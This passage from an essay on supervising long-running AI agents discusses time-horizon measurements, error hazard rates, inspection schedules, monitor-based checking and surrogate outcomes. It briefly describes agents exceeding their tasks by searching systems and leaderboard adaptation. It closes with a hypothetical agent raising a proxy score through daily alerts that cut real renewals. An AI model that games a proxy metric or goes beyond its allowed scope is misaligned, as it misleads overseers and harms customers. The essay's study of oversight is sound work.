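The human times are uncertain too. For 29% of the older tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate. ErnestScribbler (late November 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide them by 2.3. With such an error, a horizon of 40 hours could be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also change the doubling time.

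A more serious criticism is that the tasks are too tidy. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on their internal research work. Naam uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, to estimate what METR's method would have shown for the best models on September 1, and gets 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Part of the gap comes from comparing different models, and the ratios fall to 33 and 41 when Naam compares similar ones.

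METR likewise reports that agents did worse on messier tasks and that their performance "drops substantially" when it scores the work as a whole instead of with an automatic test. Code can pass every test and still be hard for a colleague to maintain. Quick checks miss such problems, and in the software tasks they seem to have missed a considerable share. But real work differs from METR's tasks in several ways at once. The instructions are vaguer, other people are involved, and newcomers lack context that regular employees have, so neither comparison shows how much of the drop comes from slow feedback.

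### Long runs that a program could reject

Some of the longest successful runs had a check that could decisively reject bad work. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether their solutions can break down. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that they can, with speeds becoming infinite under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that about 10,000 agents had found the proof in 88 hours. A proof checker could have rejected a flawed final argument soon after it was written in a formal language.

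If all 10,000 agents worked throughout, they ran for a combined 880,000 hours. Most of that time could have gone into failed ideas without affecting the result, because one correct proof was enough and wrong attempts used up only computing time. This tests reliability very differently from hiring or lending, where every decision affects somebody. The run shows that a large group of agents can find an extremely difficult proof when a check filters out their mistakes. It is much weaker evidence that any single agent can work reliably for 88 hours.

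The formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem took longer, eleven days, but was in one respect easier to supervise. Mathematicians have had a proof since the 1990s, so the task was to rewrite known mathematics in a language that a program can check. A proof checker can test each intermediate result as soon as an agent writes it down, so it can reject errors throughout the run. The theorem is also short. It states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than two. A reader can confirm in a minute that the formal version means the same thing, whereas the same comparison for Navier–Stokes takes an expert.

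Software tests are weaker than proof checkers because they cover only the cases somebody thought of, but they are also quick. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini described how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates human-readable code into processor instructions. Existing collections of test programs could reject a faulty change within minutes. The agents divided up the failing tests and made steady progress until they reached the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Compiling the kernel was in effect a single test, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes.

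Carlini made it possible for agents to work on different bugs by compiling most of the Linux kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection with the new one. If the kernel then failed, the fault was probably in the selected files. Neither this arrangement nor the earlier one required waiting for a later outcome, but this one gave the agents information they could use. The finished compiler could build Linux, but the programs it produced ran slowly, and the tests had mainly checked whether programs gave the right answers.

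The run also did better than the time-horizon figures might suggest. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR employee, mentions agents writing a C compiler and a web browser, jobs that would take people weeks or months. It reports that the results were imperfect but better than a naive reading of the agents' measured horizons would have predicted. Good tests are only part of the explanation, because all of these jobs also had very precise specifications and large budgets, and many agents worked on the compiler in parallel.

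### Long runs with weaker signals

Quick checks on individual steps don't guarantee that a long project goes in a useful direction. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), one agent spent about ten weeks designing an image-recognition network. The network had to be of an unusual type that compares the features it has computed rather than different parts of the picture. The agent proposed one change at a time, trained the altered network and measured its accuracy. It kept the change if accuracy improved and reverted it otherwise. Half of the substantive training runs took less than about two and a half hours, although the longest took six days.

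Nine of the agent's first 13 proposals succeeded, and the first one added 21 percentage points to the network's accuracy on a standard set of small images. Of the next 29 proposals, only six helped, by an average of 0.17 points. The agent kept adjusting the same settings and failed to detect that it had exhausted the gains from them.

People then gave the agent access to research papers and let it change the code more freely. The share of proposals that altered code rose from 5% to 76%, and the best accuracy rose from 95.1% to 96.6%. Safdar and Saadeldin note that several things changed at once and that this was one run with one agent. Still, the agent had received scores just as quickly during the unproductive stretch, but it had no sign that it should try something else until a person supplied one.

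A later stage, which used a larger and harder set of images, ended similarly. Only two of 18 proposals improved the network, by 0.26 points in total. The agent wrote in its log that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but then proposed another variation on the same idea.

The rule for accepting changes may have made this worse, because the agent had to discard anything that didn't improve the score at once, and a bold redesign often needs several adjustments before it does. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of the agent's preference for small steps to this rule, and the rest to caution after failures and reliance on familiar papers. If they are right, checking each step against an immediate score can make an agent more short-sighted. A supervisor who checks more often should therefore consider what the agent must show at each check.

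Early scores can also mislead when conditions change. Removing a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training raised accuracy by 0.46 points on the first set of images, but lowered it by 0.60 points with a larger network and more categories. The original results were correct, but the agent treated them as a proxy for performance on a different problem. It carried over its old settings and didn't retest them until a person told it to.

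In *AutoFyn Technical Report*, Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues (2026) tested AutoFyn, a system that runs agents over many rounds, in three domains with checks of different strength. Each round starts with a fresh session, and the system carries over only written records and files. A round counts as progress only if something outside the model confirms it. The table lists the domains from the weakest check to the strongest.

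| Domain | Check during the run | What a pass leaves open | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | A search for counterexamples and errors in algebra | Whether the proof is sound | Four of five models beat their scores in their developers' own coding tools, by 2 to 11.3 points out of 42 |
| Data science | A comparison with hidden correct answers | Whether the method works on other data | First place on a public leaderboard |
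| Computer security | Running an attack against the target software | How serious the weakness is | More than 150 weaknesses found; maintainers have confirmed 16 of 43 reports, and 27 are still open |

The results don't show that stronger checks led to better work, because each domain uses a different measure, and an 11-point gain in an olympiad can't be compared with finding 16 confirmed weaknesses. The olympiad comparison at least uses the same models with and without AutoFyn, and the gains came in the domain with the weakest check, though the fifth model, Claude Fable 5, had a perfect score either way. But Hasan and colleagues point out that the systems also differed in running time, tools and number of agents, so they can't say which difference mattered.

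The leaderboard ranking may also partly reflect adaptation to the benchmark's particular cases, because AutoFyn received a case-by-case breakdown after each round and used it to improve the agent it later submitted. In security, the maintainers' confirmations provide a second, slower judgement that AutoFyn could not tune itself against. Quick feedback didn't always lead to quick progress in the security work. In one run, AutoFyn confirmed 13 attacks by the eighth round but didn't complete the next and last one until round 129.

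Kosmos, a research agent that reads papers and analyses data in runs of up to 12 hours, offers a more direct comparison because one system produced all the statements. For *Kosmos* (Mitchener et al., 2025), independent scientists assessed 102 statements from the agent's reports. They judged 85.5% of the statements based on data analysis accurate, and 82.1% of those based on published papers, but only 57.9% of those that combined findings into an interpretation. A reviewer can rerun an analysis or look up a paper, while confirming an interpretation may take new experiments. The agent could also test its code during the run but had no comparable way to test its interpretations.

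Overall, 79.4% of the statements were accurate, a figure that hides this difference. A reader who checked a few calculations and found them correct might trust the conclusions too much. However, interpretation is also harder for people, and scientists can disagree about whether an interpretation is accurate. The lower accuracy of the interpretations is probably due to the harder task and uncertain scoring as well as the missing feedback.

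### Is it the feedback or the training?

Agents perform best where results are quick to check, but this doesn't prove that they need quick feedback while they work. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training reinforces the behaviour that scores well. This is much easier when a program can score the attempts. Newsroom America reports that the method has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a new research direction. A model may therefore be good at software because it practised on millions of programs, whether or not it can run tests during a task.

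The same problem affects time horizons. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the older tasks, argues that those tasks measure exactly what AI companies focus on, including cybersecurity challenges and machine-learning engineering. A company could raise its model's horizon by collecting more training examples of these types. The model would really improve at those skills, but the improvement might not carry over to hiring or drug discovery.

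Publication also favours successes, because an organisation has more reason to announce a proof that passed a checker than to describe long runs that produced nothing. Where results are slow, this bias could for a while make agents look better than it does where feedback is quick, because a company can announce an agent's promising drug candidates years before most of them fail.

Some evidence suggests that feedback during a run matters in its own right. The agents building the compiler started making progress again after Carlini changed the kernel test, even though they got no new training. The architecture agent worked on a type of network that its designers chose partly because the model would have seen few examples of it. Standard designs usually run several attention calculations, called heads, side by side. The agent tried this twice, got worse results both times and kept a single head.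 Quick results seem to have corrected a habit that the model had probably learned from its training data.

Other evidence suggests that fast results are not enough. During its long unproductive stretch, the same agent received a score after every experiment and still did not detect that it needed to change course. Newsroom America gives choosing a direction as its example of a skill that is hard to teach through reinforcement learning. Frequent scores did not help the agent with this, but better training might have.

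A direct experiment would give the same agent the same tasks and vary only how long it waits for feedback. For instance, an agent working on a set of programming tasks could see test results immediately in half of the runs and only at the end in the other half. Training would be identical in both groups, so a much lower success rate with delayed results would show that the agent depends heavily on feedback as it works. The experiment would not show how agents perform on tasks unlike those in training, and researchers would need to repeat it with each new generation of models.

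A company can often decide how to supervise today's agents without knowing why they do poorly on slow, ambiguous work, since they need supervision whatever the cause. The cause matters more for deciding how a limit should change. If it is mainly training, developers may be able to improve agents' performance on this work by training them on old cases with known outcomes. A company could then let its agents work unsupervised for longer, even though real results arrive no sooner. If agents depend mainly on feedback during the run, a better-trained model will still tend to drift when nothing corrects it, and the company would do better to look for earlier signals of whether the work is succeeding.

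## How often should a long run be checked?

An agent that runs for several days needs both an effective check and a schedule for it. Checking every ten minutes could take more of a reviewer's time than the agent saves, while checking once a week could let an error do damage for days. Maintenance engineers face a similar choice with machines that can fail without anyone noticing. *An Estimation Method Using Periodic Inspection of Indicators* (2016) points out that periodic inspection reveals such a failure only at the next visit. Engineers therefore weigh the cost of inspecting against the damage a fault does in the meantime. To apply their method to agents, a company first needs to estimate how often agents make serious errors.

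### Estimating the error rate

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to get this estimate from METR's time horizons. Ord's hypothesis was that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, however far it has already got. If so, its chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours is

chance of success = e^(−λt)

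where λ is the hazard rate. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, and the agent's 50% horizon is its half-life.

An agent with a 50% horizon of 14 hours has a hazard rate of ln 2 ÷ 14, or about 0.05 an hour. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so this agent would complete a 28-hour task 25% of the time. Its 80% horizon would be 4.5 hours and its 99% horizon 12 minutes. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by ten. Ord drew curves of this kind over METR's results for six agents, and they fitted about as well as METR's own curves, which need an extra parameter. The curves may fit because long tasks consist of many steps and failing any one step fails the whole task.

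These hours measure human work, not the agent's running time. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) notes that AIs are usually much faster than people at the tasks they solve. If an agent works ten times as fast as a person, 0.05 errors per hour of human work becomes 0.5 errors per hour of running time. A supervisor who takes 0.05 as the rate per hour of running time will underestimate the error rate tenfold.

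The assumption of a constant hazard rate also fits the data less well than it first appeared to. It predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's method, reports that it is only a quarter to a sixth. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard rate to change during a task. The curve's shape parameter, k, is 1 if the hazard rate is constant and below 1 if it declines. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, which persuaded Ord to abandon the assumption in February 2026. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* puts k at about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people.

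At a k of 0.6, the agent with a 14-hour horizon has a 13% chance of failing in the first hour and a 3% chance of failing in the fourteenth, if it gets that far. Its 80% horizon drops to about two hours and its 99% horizon to 43 seconds. However, METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that these horizons are "deeply uncertain".

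If the hazard declines during a task, supervisors should check early and then less often. But METR's data can't establish that it does, because tasks differ in difficulty. For example, if an agent has a constant hazard of 0.2 an hour on half of its tasks and 0.02 on the other half, its average hazard starts at 0.11. After ten hours the agent has failed most of the hard tasks, so the average over the remaining tasks is below 0.05, even though the hazard has not changed within any task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves more generally that no curve of the type that METR or Hamilton fitted can rule out a hazard that rises during a task.

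A rising hazard would instead call for more frequent checks as the run goes on. Engineers inspect machine parts more often as the parts wear out. In an example from *Dynamic Inspection Planning for Systems with Individually Repairable Components* (2019), the best interval between inspections is fairly long when all the parts are new and very short when they are all close to failure. An agent could similarly become less reliable if its working memory fills up with mistakes and irrelevant material.

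Zhao also tested whether the first part of a long task is as easy as the same steps on their own. Reading METR's curve as a single process requires assuming that it is. Small open models worked through chains of arithmetic in which every step has a known answer. In the first experiment, a model attempted 100 chains eight times at each of two lengths. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. Three more experiments, one with a second model, found the same effect.

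This suggests that splitting up a long task could prevent errors as well as help catch them. But much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. When Zhao kept the lists at the same length and asked the first model for fewer steps, accuracy hardly changed. Giving an agent less material at a time may therefore help more than stopping it sooner, although arithmetic with small models is very different from office work with the best ones.

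### The inspection rule

A constant hazard is still a convenient assumption for working out a schedule. The textbook inspection rule adds a few more. Errors arrive at an average rate of λ per hour of running time, and each does h dollars of damage an hour until somebody finds it. A check costs C dollars, takes place every T hours and finds every error made since the last one. Fixing an error costs nothing extra. Since an error can happen at any point between two checks, it goes unnoticed for half the interval on average. The hourly cost is therefore

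C ÷ T + λhT ÷ 2

The first term is the cost of checking, which falls as the interval gets longer. The second is the damage from errors, which rises. Their sum is smallest when the two are equal, at

T = √(2C ÷ λh)

If a check costs $50, the agent makes 0.05 errors an hour and each error does $10 of damage an hour, the best interval between checks is 14.1 hours. Checks and damage then cost about $3.54 an hour each, or $7.07 together. These figures are illustrative, and the interval is close to the agent's half-life only by coincidence. They assume that the agent works at human speed. An agent that works ten times as fast makes 0.5 errors an hour, and the best interval falls to 4.5 hours, during which it does 45 hours' worth of human work.

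Moderate errors in the failure rate λ add little to the hourly cost, because the recommended interval depends on the square root of λ. Checking twice or half as often as the rule recommends raises the cost by only 25%. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the choice of tasks alone often makes horizons uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. An error of that size in λ would raise the cost by about 6%. But if an agent fails 36 times as often on real work as on METR's tasks, roughly the gap Naam estimated between comparable models, the best interval drops from 14.1 hours to 2.4.

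The rule also counts every error separately. If instead the first serious error ruins the run and later ones do no further damage, the best interval is about 19 hours, but checking every 14 hours would cost only 3% more.

Computer scientists use almost the same formula to decide how often a long calculation should save its progress in case of a crash. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) derived a version for agents that return to the last verified point after an error, so the damage is the work they have to repeat. They estimated GPT-6 Astra's error rates on one set of tasks and used them to forecast which interval would have the lowest total overhead on another. The forecast picked the best of the tested intervals for every level of overhead they assigned to a check. This is good evidence for the rule where a program can judge each segment of work immediately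 and the agent can redo anything that fails. They didn't test delayed verdicts or damage outside the computer.

### What a delayed verdict changes

Some checks, such as laboratory tests, take days to give a result. If the result arrives d hours after the check and the agent keeps working in the meantime, every error does damage for another d hours, which adds λhd to the hourly cost. This amount doesn't depend on T, the time between checks, so the best interval stays the same.

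A 100-hour delay in verdicts raises the hourly cost in the example from about $7 to $57, but the company should still check every 14.1 hours. If the agent's work is worth $30 an hour, using the agent is worthwhile when verdicts are immediate but not when they take 100 hours. Under these assumptions, delay affects whether to delegate the work but not how often to check it. Similarly, the exposure argument limited how much work an agent does more directly than how long its runs last.

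A company could instead hold back the agent's work and make the agent wait for each verdict. Errors would then do no damage during the wait, but equipment would sit idle and work would be delivered late. If that costs $2 an hour, a 100-hour wait raises the cost of each check from $50 to $250. The best interval then grows to about 32 hours of work, so in this case slow feedback is a reason to check less often.

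Delayed verdicts can also shorten the best interval between checks if damage speeds up over time. A wrong figure in a company's accounts may do little harm on the first day and much more once other people have used it in their own reports. Suppose an error's total damage in dollars is half the square of the number of hours it goes unnoticed, or $50 after ten hours and $5,000 after 100. The best interval is 14.4 hours with immediate verdicts, but 4.4 hours with a 100-hour delay. By the time a delayed verdict arrives, each error is doing at least $100 of damage an hour, so finding it slightly sooner prevents more damage.

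Even then, the schedule makes only a modest difference. With the 100-hour delay, checking every 4.4 hours instead of every 14.4 lowers the hourly cost from $291 to $272. The delay itself accounts for $250 of that, which checking more often can't reduce.

### Errors that the check cannot see

The rule so far assumes that a check finds every error. If checks miss a share b of errors, the blind share, and these are discovered only when the real outcome appears D hours later, they add λhbD to the hourly cost. With a blind share of 20% and an outcome that takes 2,000 hours, or about twelve weeks of continuous running, the agent makes an error that checks miss every 100 hours on average, and each one does $20,000 of damage before anyone discovers it. That adds $200 an hour, however often the company checks.

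The best interval rises slightly to 15.8 hours, because each check now has fewer errors to find. The table compares the cases, all with an error rate of 0.05 an hour and a cost of $50 per check.

| Assumptions | Best interval | Hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Steady damage, immediate verdict | 14.1 hours | $7 |
| Steady damage, verdict after 100 hours | 14.1 hours | $57 |
| Accelerating damage, immediate verdict | 14.4 hours | $5 |
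| Accelerating damage, verdict after 100 hours | 4.4 hours | $272 |
| Steady damage, 20% of errors invisible for 2,000 hours | 15.8 hours | $206 |

In the last case, making checks free and continuous would save about $6 an hour, while halving the blind share would save nearly $100. A company in this position should improve its check before paying for more frequent ones. But the calculation is only as accurate as its estimate of the blind share, b, which a company can't measure directly until some real outcomes have arrived.

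Checks also can't stop an agent from making new errors. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) models a chain of agents in which each one may inherit an error from the last or make a new one. Checking the incoming work removes only the inherited errors. Suppose an error costs $100, the incoming work is faulty 10% of the time, and an agent makes a new error 20% of the time. The expected cost is $28 without a check and $20 with a perfect one, so the check is worth at most $8. If most errors are new, a more reliable agent helps more than another check.

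### Scheduled checks by people

These calculations assume that each check takes a fixed amount of effort, but people also have to find and correct the agent's mistakes. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people supervise agents on everyday tasks, such as booking a trip, before testing their own checking schedule. When the final result looked wrong, participants usually went back to the beginning, looked for the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it and waited for it to redo everything after that point. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. Checking every step was also unpopular, and one participant said it would be easier to do the task alone.

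Zhou and colleagues built a model that estimates how long each of these activities takes and places checks to minimize the expected total time. They asked 48 people to supervise simulated agents in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. The tasks had eight to 16 steps, and the model used an assumed accuracy of 87.5% to 93% per step, depending on the task. Each participant did every type of task twice, once with a check only at the end and once with checks where the model placed them.

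The extra checks reduced the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 seconds to 228.9. People spent more time confirming that the work was correct, but less time looking for mistakes and waiting for the agent to redo its work. Each confirmation was 38% quicker because it covered fewer steps. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the extra checks.

The checks reduced the time taken by about 29% when the agent made its mistake early and by about 2% when it made it in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late. An early mistake spoils more of the later work, so a check near the beginning is valuable even if the hazard rate is constant.

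The 13.54% probably overstates what such a schedule would save with today's agents. Both runs in each comparison contained an error in the same place, and the additional checks would only have taken up time on a run without errors. When Zhou and colleagues simulated a 16-step task with agents of varying reliability, the best schedule was to check almost every step if the agent got 70% of steps right or fewer, but only once, at the end, if it got 99% right. Participants could also see mistakes on the screen as soon as they looked. The model counted only their time, but preventing a wrong payment or an email to the wrong person would justify a check that wastes a few seconds.

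### Fixed and adaptive schedules for coding agents

The right interval can also vary between runs by the same agent. In *Cadence*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent based on GPT-5-mini attempt 300 real software issues, and it resolved 145 on its own. They then added a monitor, the stronger model GPT-5.2, which read the agent's recent work every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps and offered advice.

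On the 155 tasks it had previously failed, the agent succeeded 24% of the time when checked every three steps and 14% when checked every 15. On the tasks it had already solved, it succeeded at least 88% of the time at every interval, and checking every 15 steps used a third less computing than checking every three. Close supervision therefore mattered mainly for failing runs. Chance may explain part of the results, since agents often do better or worse on a second attempt at the same task.

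A supervisor doesn't know in advance which runs will fail, so Cadence, Wang and colleagues' system, adjusts the interval between checks during the run. It starts by checking every five steps and adds two steps to the interval after each check that finds no serious problem, up to a maximum of 20. If the monitor finds that the agent is stuck or about to make things worse, it discards the agent's next step before that step takes effect and goes back to checking every five steps.

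Cadence raised the share of issues resolved by an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 17% to 42.3%. The best fixed schedule, with advice every five steps, reached 34% and used far more computing. Most of Cadence's advantage over this schedule seems to have come from its power to block a step, while adaptive scheduling mainly reduced the computing used for checks. When Wang and colleagues gave the five-step schedule the same power, it reached 42% and used 17% more computing than Cadence. With this power, checking every three steps reached 45.7%, although the difference from Cadence could be due to chance, and checking every seven steps reached only 33.3%.

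Wang and colleagues also examined 284 failed runs and blamed only 8% on a first check that came too late. In half of the runs, the monitor misdiagnosed the problem or gave poor advice, and in most of the others, the agent did not fully follow good advice. Checking more often would not necessarily have fixed either problem. Cadence also had less room to improve better agents, raising GPT-5-mini's success rate only from 48.3% to 53%.

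*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) found that fixed schedules did worse than checks triggered by a learned warning signal for agents that operate websites and desktop programs. It tested fixed schedules with a check every three, five or seven steps. On a set of long desktop tasks, the best fixed schedule was competitive in accuracy but cost substantially more. On shorter web tasks, it was less accurate and more expensive, probably because a check every few steps is less likely to come at a useful moment in a short run.

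### Do agents check their own work?

Companies could schedule fewer outside checks if agents reliably tested their own work, but many agents don't by default. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) found that seven models followed only 6% to 14% of their file edits with a recognised checking command before the next edit. When the system reminded them after an edit, they ran a check within two turns 58% to 72% of the time. A reminder costs very little, so companies may want to add one before paying for more human reviews.

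Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, studied checking habits the way medical researchers study smoking, by recording whether agents chose to check without telling them to. The 106 agents, based on nine models, each completed the same 20 data-analysis tasks. An agent counted as checking if it looked at the data before deciding how to analyse it, for instance by making sure body-mass figures were in valid units. Agents checked on 76% of the tasks and gave a wrong or missing answer on 30%.

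Agents that had checked more often on earlier tasks were less likely to get the next one wrong. After adjusting for the model and the task, an increase in checking of one standard deviation, a typical difference between agents, was associated with 0.82 times the odds of a wrong answer. This estimate is quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.67 to 0.98. An odds ratio of 0.82 corresponds to an error rate of about 26% instead of 30%. If checking caused the improvement, there would have been about 7% fewer wrong answers had every agent checked as often as the most careful quarter. However, the agents chose whether to check, so the careful ones may also have been more accurate for other reasons.

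The agents checked less often over time, on 83% of the first ten tasks but only 68% of the last ten. Wrong answers fell slightly, from 31% to 29%. The agents could carry notes from one task to the next, so they may have needed fewer checks as they learned what to expect. Even so, a supervisor who sees careful work at the start of a long assignment can't assume the agent will keep working that way.

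In a second study, Jiang and Colditz looked for warning signs in 200 agents that worked through 18 tasks each. Some agents opened files in their task folder that they didn't need, which they had been neither told nor forbidden to do. Their odds of later going beyond the task, for example by searching the rest of the system, were about twice those of agents that had never opened such files. A supervisor could run an additional check after a harmless event like this.

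### When errors come in clusters

The inspection rule assumes that one error doesn't make another more likely. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, tested this by comparing two kinds of forecast. One used only the context of the work, such as the project and how long the session had lasted. The other also used earlier errors, through a Hawkes model, in which each error temporarily raises the rate of further errors.

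The first dataset contained 163 recorded sessions of coding agents. Yan and colleagues fitted both forecasts on some of the sessions and tested them on the other 78, which contained 52 errors. The forecast with a memory of earlier errors predicted their timing better, by the equivalent of giving each error about 20% more probability on average. The memory also improved forecasts on a second dataset of 950 runs with 270 failures. Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, because the labels in the first dataset are provisional and they chose this version of the model after trying others.

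If errors cluster, a supervisor who has just seen one should check again soon. For example, an agent might normally make 0.02 errors an hour. Each error raises the rate to about 0.44 an hour, and the increase then halves every hour. Over a long period this agent averages 0.05 errors an hour, the same as in the earlier examples, but just after an error its rate is more than 20 times the normal level.

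When errors cluster, a fixed schedule does no worse than the rule predicts, as long as the average error rate stays the same. But because errors cluster, a schedule that responds to them could do better, as Cadence did when it saved computing on healthy runs. If correcting one error also prevents later ones, checks are worth more than the rule assumes and should be more frequent.

Errors may also cluster because some tasks are harder than others, in which case an error may be a sign of a difficult session without causing the errors that follow. Yan and colleagues adjusted for the context they could observe, but not for all differences in difficulty. Both explanations justify closer supervision after an error, but the supervisor's next step depends on which one is right. If a false statement in the agent's notes is causing more mistakes, removing it may solve the problem, while a task that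 is too hard for the agent should go to a person or a better model.

Yan and colleagues then used a simulation to study when a person should take over from an agent and when to hand the work back. A policy that responded to recent errors scored better than leaving either the agent or the person in charge throughout. When the simulated agent started in control, the share of time under human control rose from 1% to 74% as each error's effect on later errors grew from half to one and a half times its normal strength. The cost of human work mattered about as much. Raising it from 25% below normal to 25% above cut the human share from 76% to 14%. These percentages depend on the simulation's assumptions, including that checking makes errors less likely to spread, so they don't indicate how much supervision a real agent needs.

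The simulation also assumes that the supervisor sees each error promptly. Yan and colleagues leave detection delays to future work, noting that such delays could let errors accumulate before anyone takes over. In the numerical example, a verdict that arrives 100 hours after an error doesn't help schedule the next check, because the additional risk has disappeared by then. A late verdict is still useful if the cause persists, as when a hiring agent keeps applying the same faulty criterion. For errors that come in short bursts, an adaptive schedule needs a signal within hours, even if the real outcome takes months.

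## When can early measurements or simulations stand in for the outcome?

A company that can't wait for the real outcome can rely on a proxy, which medical researchers call a surrogate outcome. In a trial, for example, they might measure blood pressure after a few weeks instead of counting strokes over ten years. A surrogate would let supervisors judge an agent's work much sooner, but if it predicts the real outcome poorly, they could give more freedom to an agent that is doing harm.

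### What makes an early measurement valid?

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the standard condition in 1989. If A is the action, S the early measurement and Y the final outcome, S is a valid surrogate when

P(Y | S, A) = P(Y | S)

This condition means that once you know the early measurement, knowing the action doesn't help you predict the outcome any better. For example, patients with the same blood pressure would need to have the same risk of stroke whether or not they took the drug. This requires the action to affect the outcome only through the early measurement.

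An early measurement can be correlated with the outcome and still be a poor substitute for it. Heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors gave many of them drugs that suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial enrolled over 1,700 patients at 27 centres between 1986 and 1989 to test whether the drugs saved lives. The researchers first tried the drugs on each patient and kept only those whose extra beats went away, so everyone in the main comparison had responded well by the early measure. Over an average of ten months' follow-up, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

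The drugs suppressed the extra heartbeats, but they could also cause more dangerous rhythms. Researchers had to compare deaths with those in a placebo group to find the problem, because counting extra beats more often would not have revealed it.

In CAST the drugs had an effect that the early measurement missed. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes another way for a surrogate to fail. Even if the action works entirely through the early measurement, something unrecorded may influence both the measurement and the outcome. For instance, people who like an app use it often and keep their subscriptions. If a promotion gets indifferent people to use it more, predictions based on past data will overstate how many of them will stay. In the worst case short-term engagement rises while long-term retention falls, which statisticians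 call the surrogate paradox.

### Combining several early measurements

A single measurement can easily miss some of an action's effects. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, therefore combine several into one prediction. An analyst first takes past data in which both the early measurements and the final outcome are known, and fits a model of the expected outcome:

index = E[Y | S, X]

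S is the full set of early measurements, and X is what was known about each person beforehand, such as age. The analyst then runs a new experiment, collects only the early measurements, and calculates the index for each person. The average index of people who received the action, minus the average of those who didn't, is an estimate of the action's effect on the final outcome.

Athey and colleagues tried this on a job-training programme in California, which had assigned welfare recipients at random and had nine years of employment records. The first six quarters of data would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over the nine years. The standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, was 35% smaller than with the full records. The researchers would have needed about 2.4 times as many participants to get the same precision from the full records.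 The index is more precise because it leaves out later changes in people's employment that have nothing to do with the programme.

This precision is useful only if the estimate is unbiased. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions this depends on. First, nothing unrecorded may influence both who receives the action and their outcomes, which random assignment ensures. Second, Prentice's condition must hold for the early measurements taken together, given what was known beforehand. Third, the early measurements must predict the outcome in the new experiment as they did in the past data. A recession could violate the third assumption by making early employment a poorer guide to later employment.

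Analysts can partly test the assumptions against outcomes that arrive before the final one. If six months of data failed to predict the results at two years, they aren't a reliable basis for predicting year nine. An accurate prediction of the two-year results is reassuring, but an effect could still appear later.

Companies often use a simpler method, which *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, describes as the "autosurrogate". They measure the change in a metric during a short experiment, perhaps multiply it by a conversion factor, and use the result as an estimate of the long-run change in the same metric. This estimate can be badly wrong when the early and late effects are in opposite directions.

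*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes how The Boston Globe offered discounts to digital subscribers who might cancel. With more than one month of data, a surrogate index, which predicts a long-term outcome from early measurements, gave estimates of the discounts' effect that were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. But a policy that chose discounts to maximise revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the newspaper's existing policy. A discount lowers revenue at once and pays off only if the subscriber stays, so early revenue alone is a poor guide to its value.

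### When an agent optimises the early measurement

The index worked for ordinary discounts that The Boston Globe had tested in an experiment. But an agent trying to raise an index may find actions that nobody had tried when the past data were collected.

Suppose a company sells yearly subscriptions to a budgeting app. Of every 1,000 past customers, 500 were still opening the app after a month, and 80% of them renewed. The other 500 had stopped opening it, and 40% of them renewed. The company asks an agent to increase renewals and scores it every month with the formula

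predicted renewals = 0.8 × active customers + 0.4 × inactive customers

The agent could write a better setup guide, which would turn 100 inactive customers into satisfied, active ones. Or it could send everyone daily alerts, which would lead 400 inactive customers to open the app to dismiss the alerts, without liking it any better. The annoyance would lower every customer's chance of renewing by ten percentage points.

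| Action | Active customers | Predicted renewals | Actual renewals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 500 | 600 | 600 |
| Better setup guide | 600 | 640 | 640 |
| Daily alerts | 900 | 760 | 500 |

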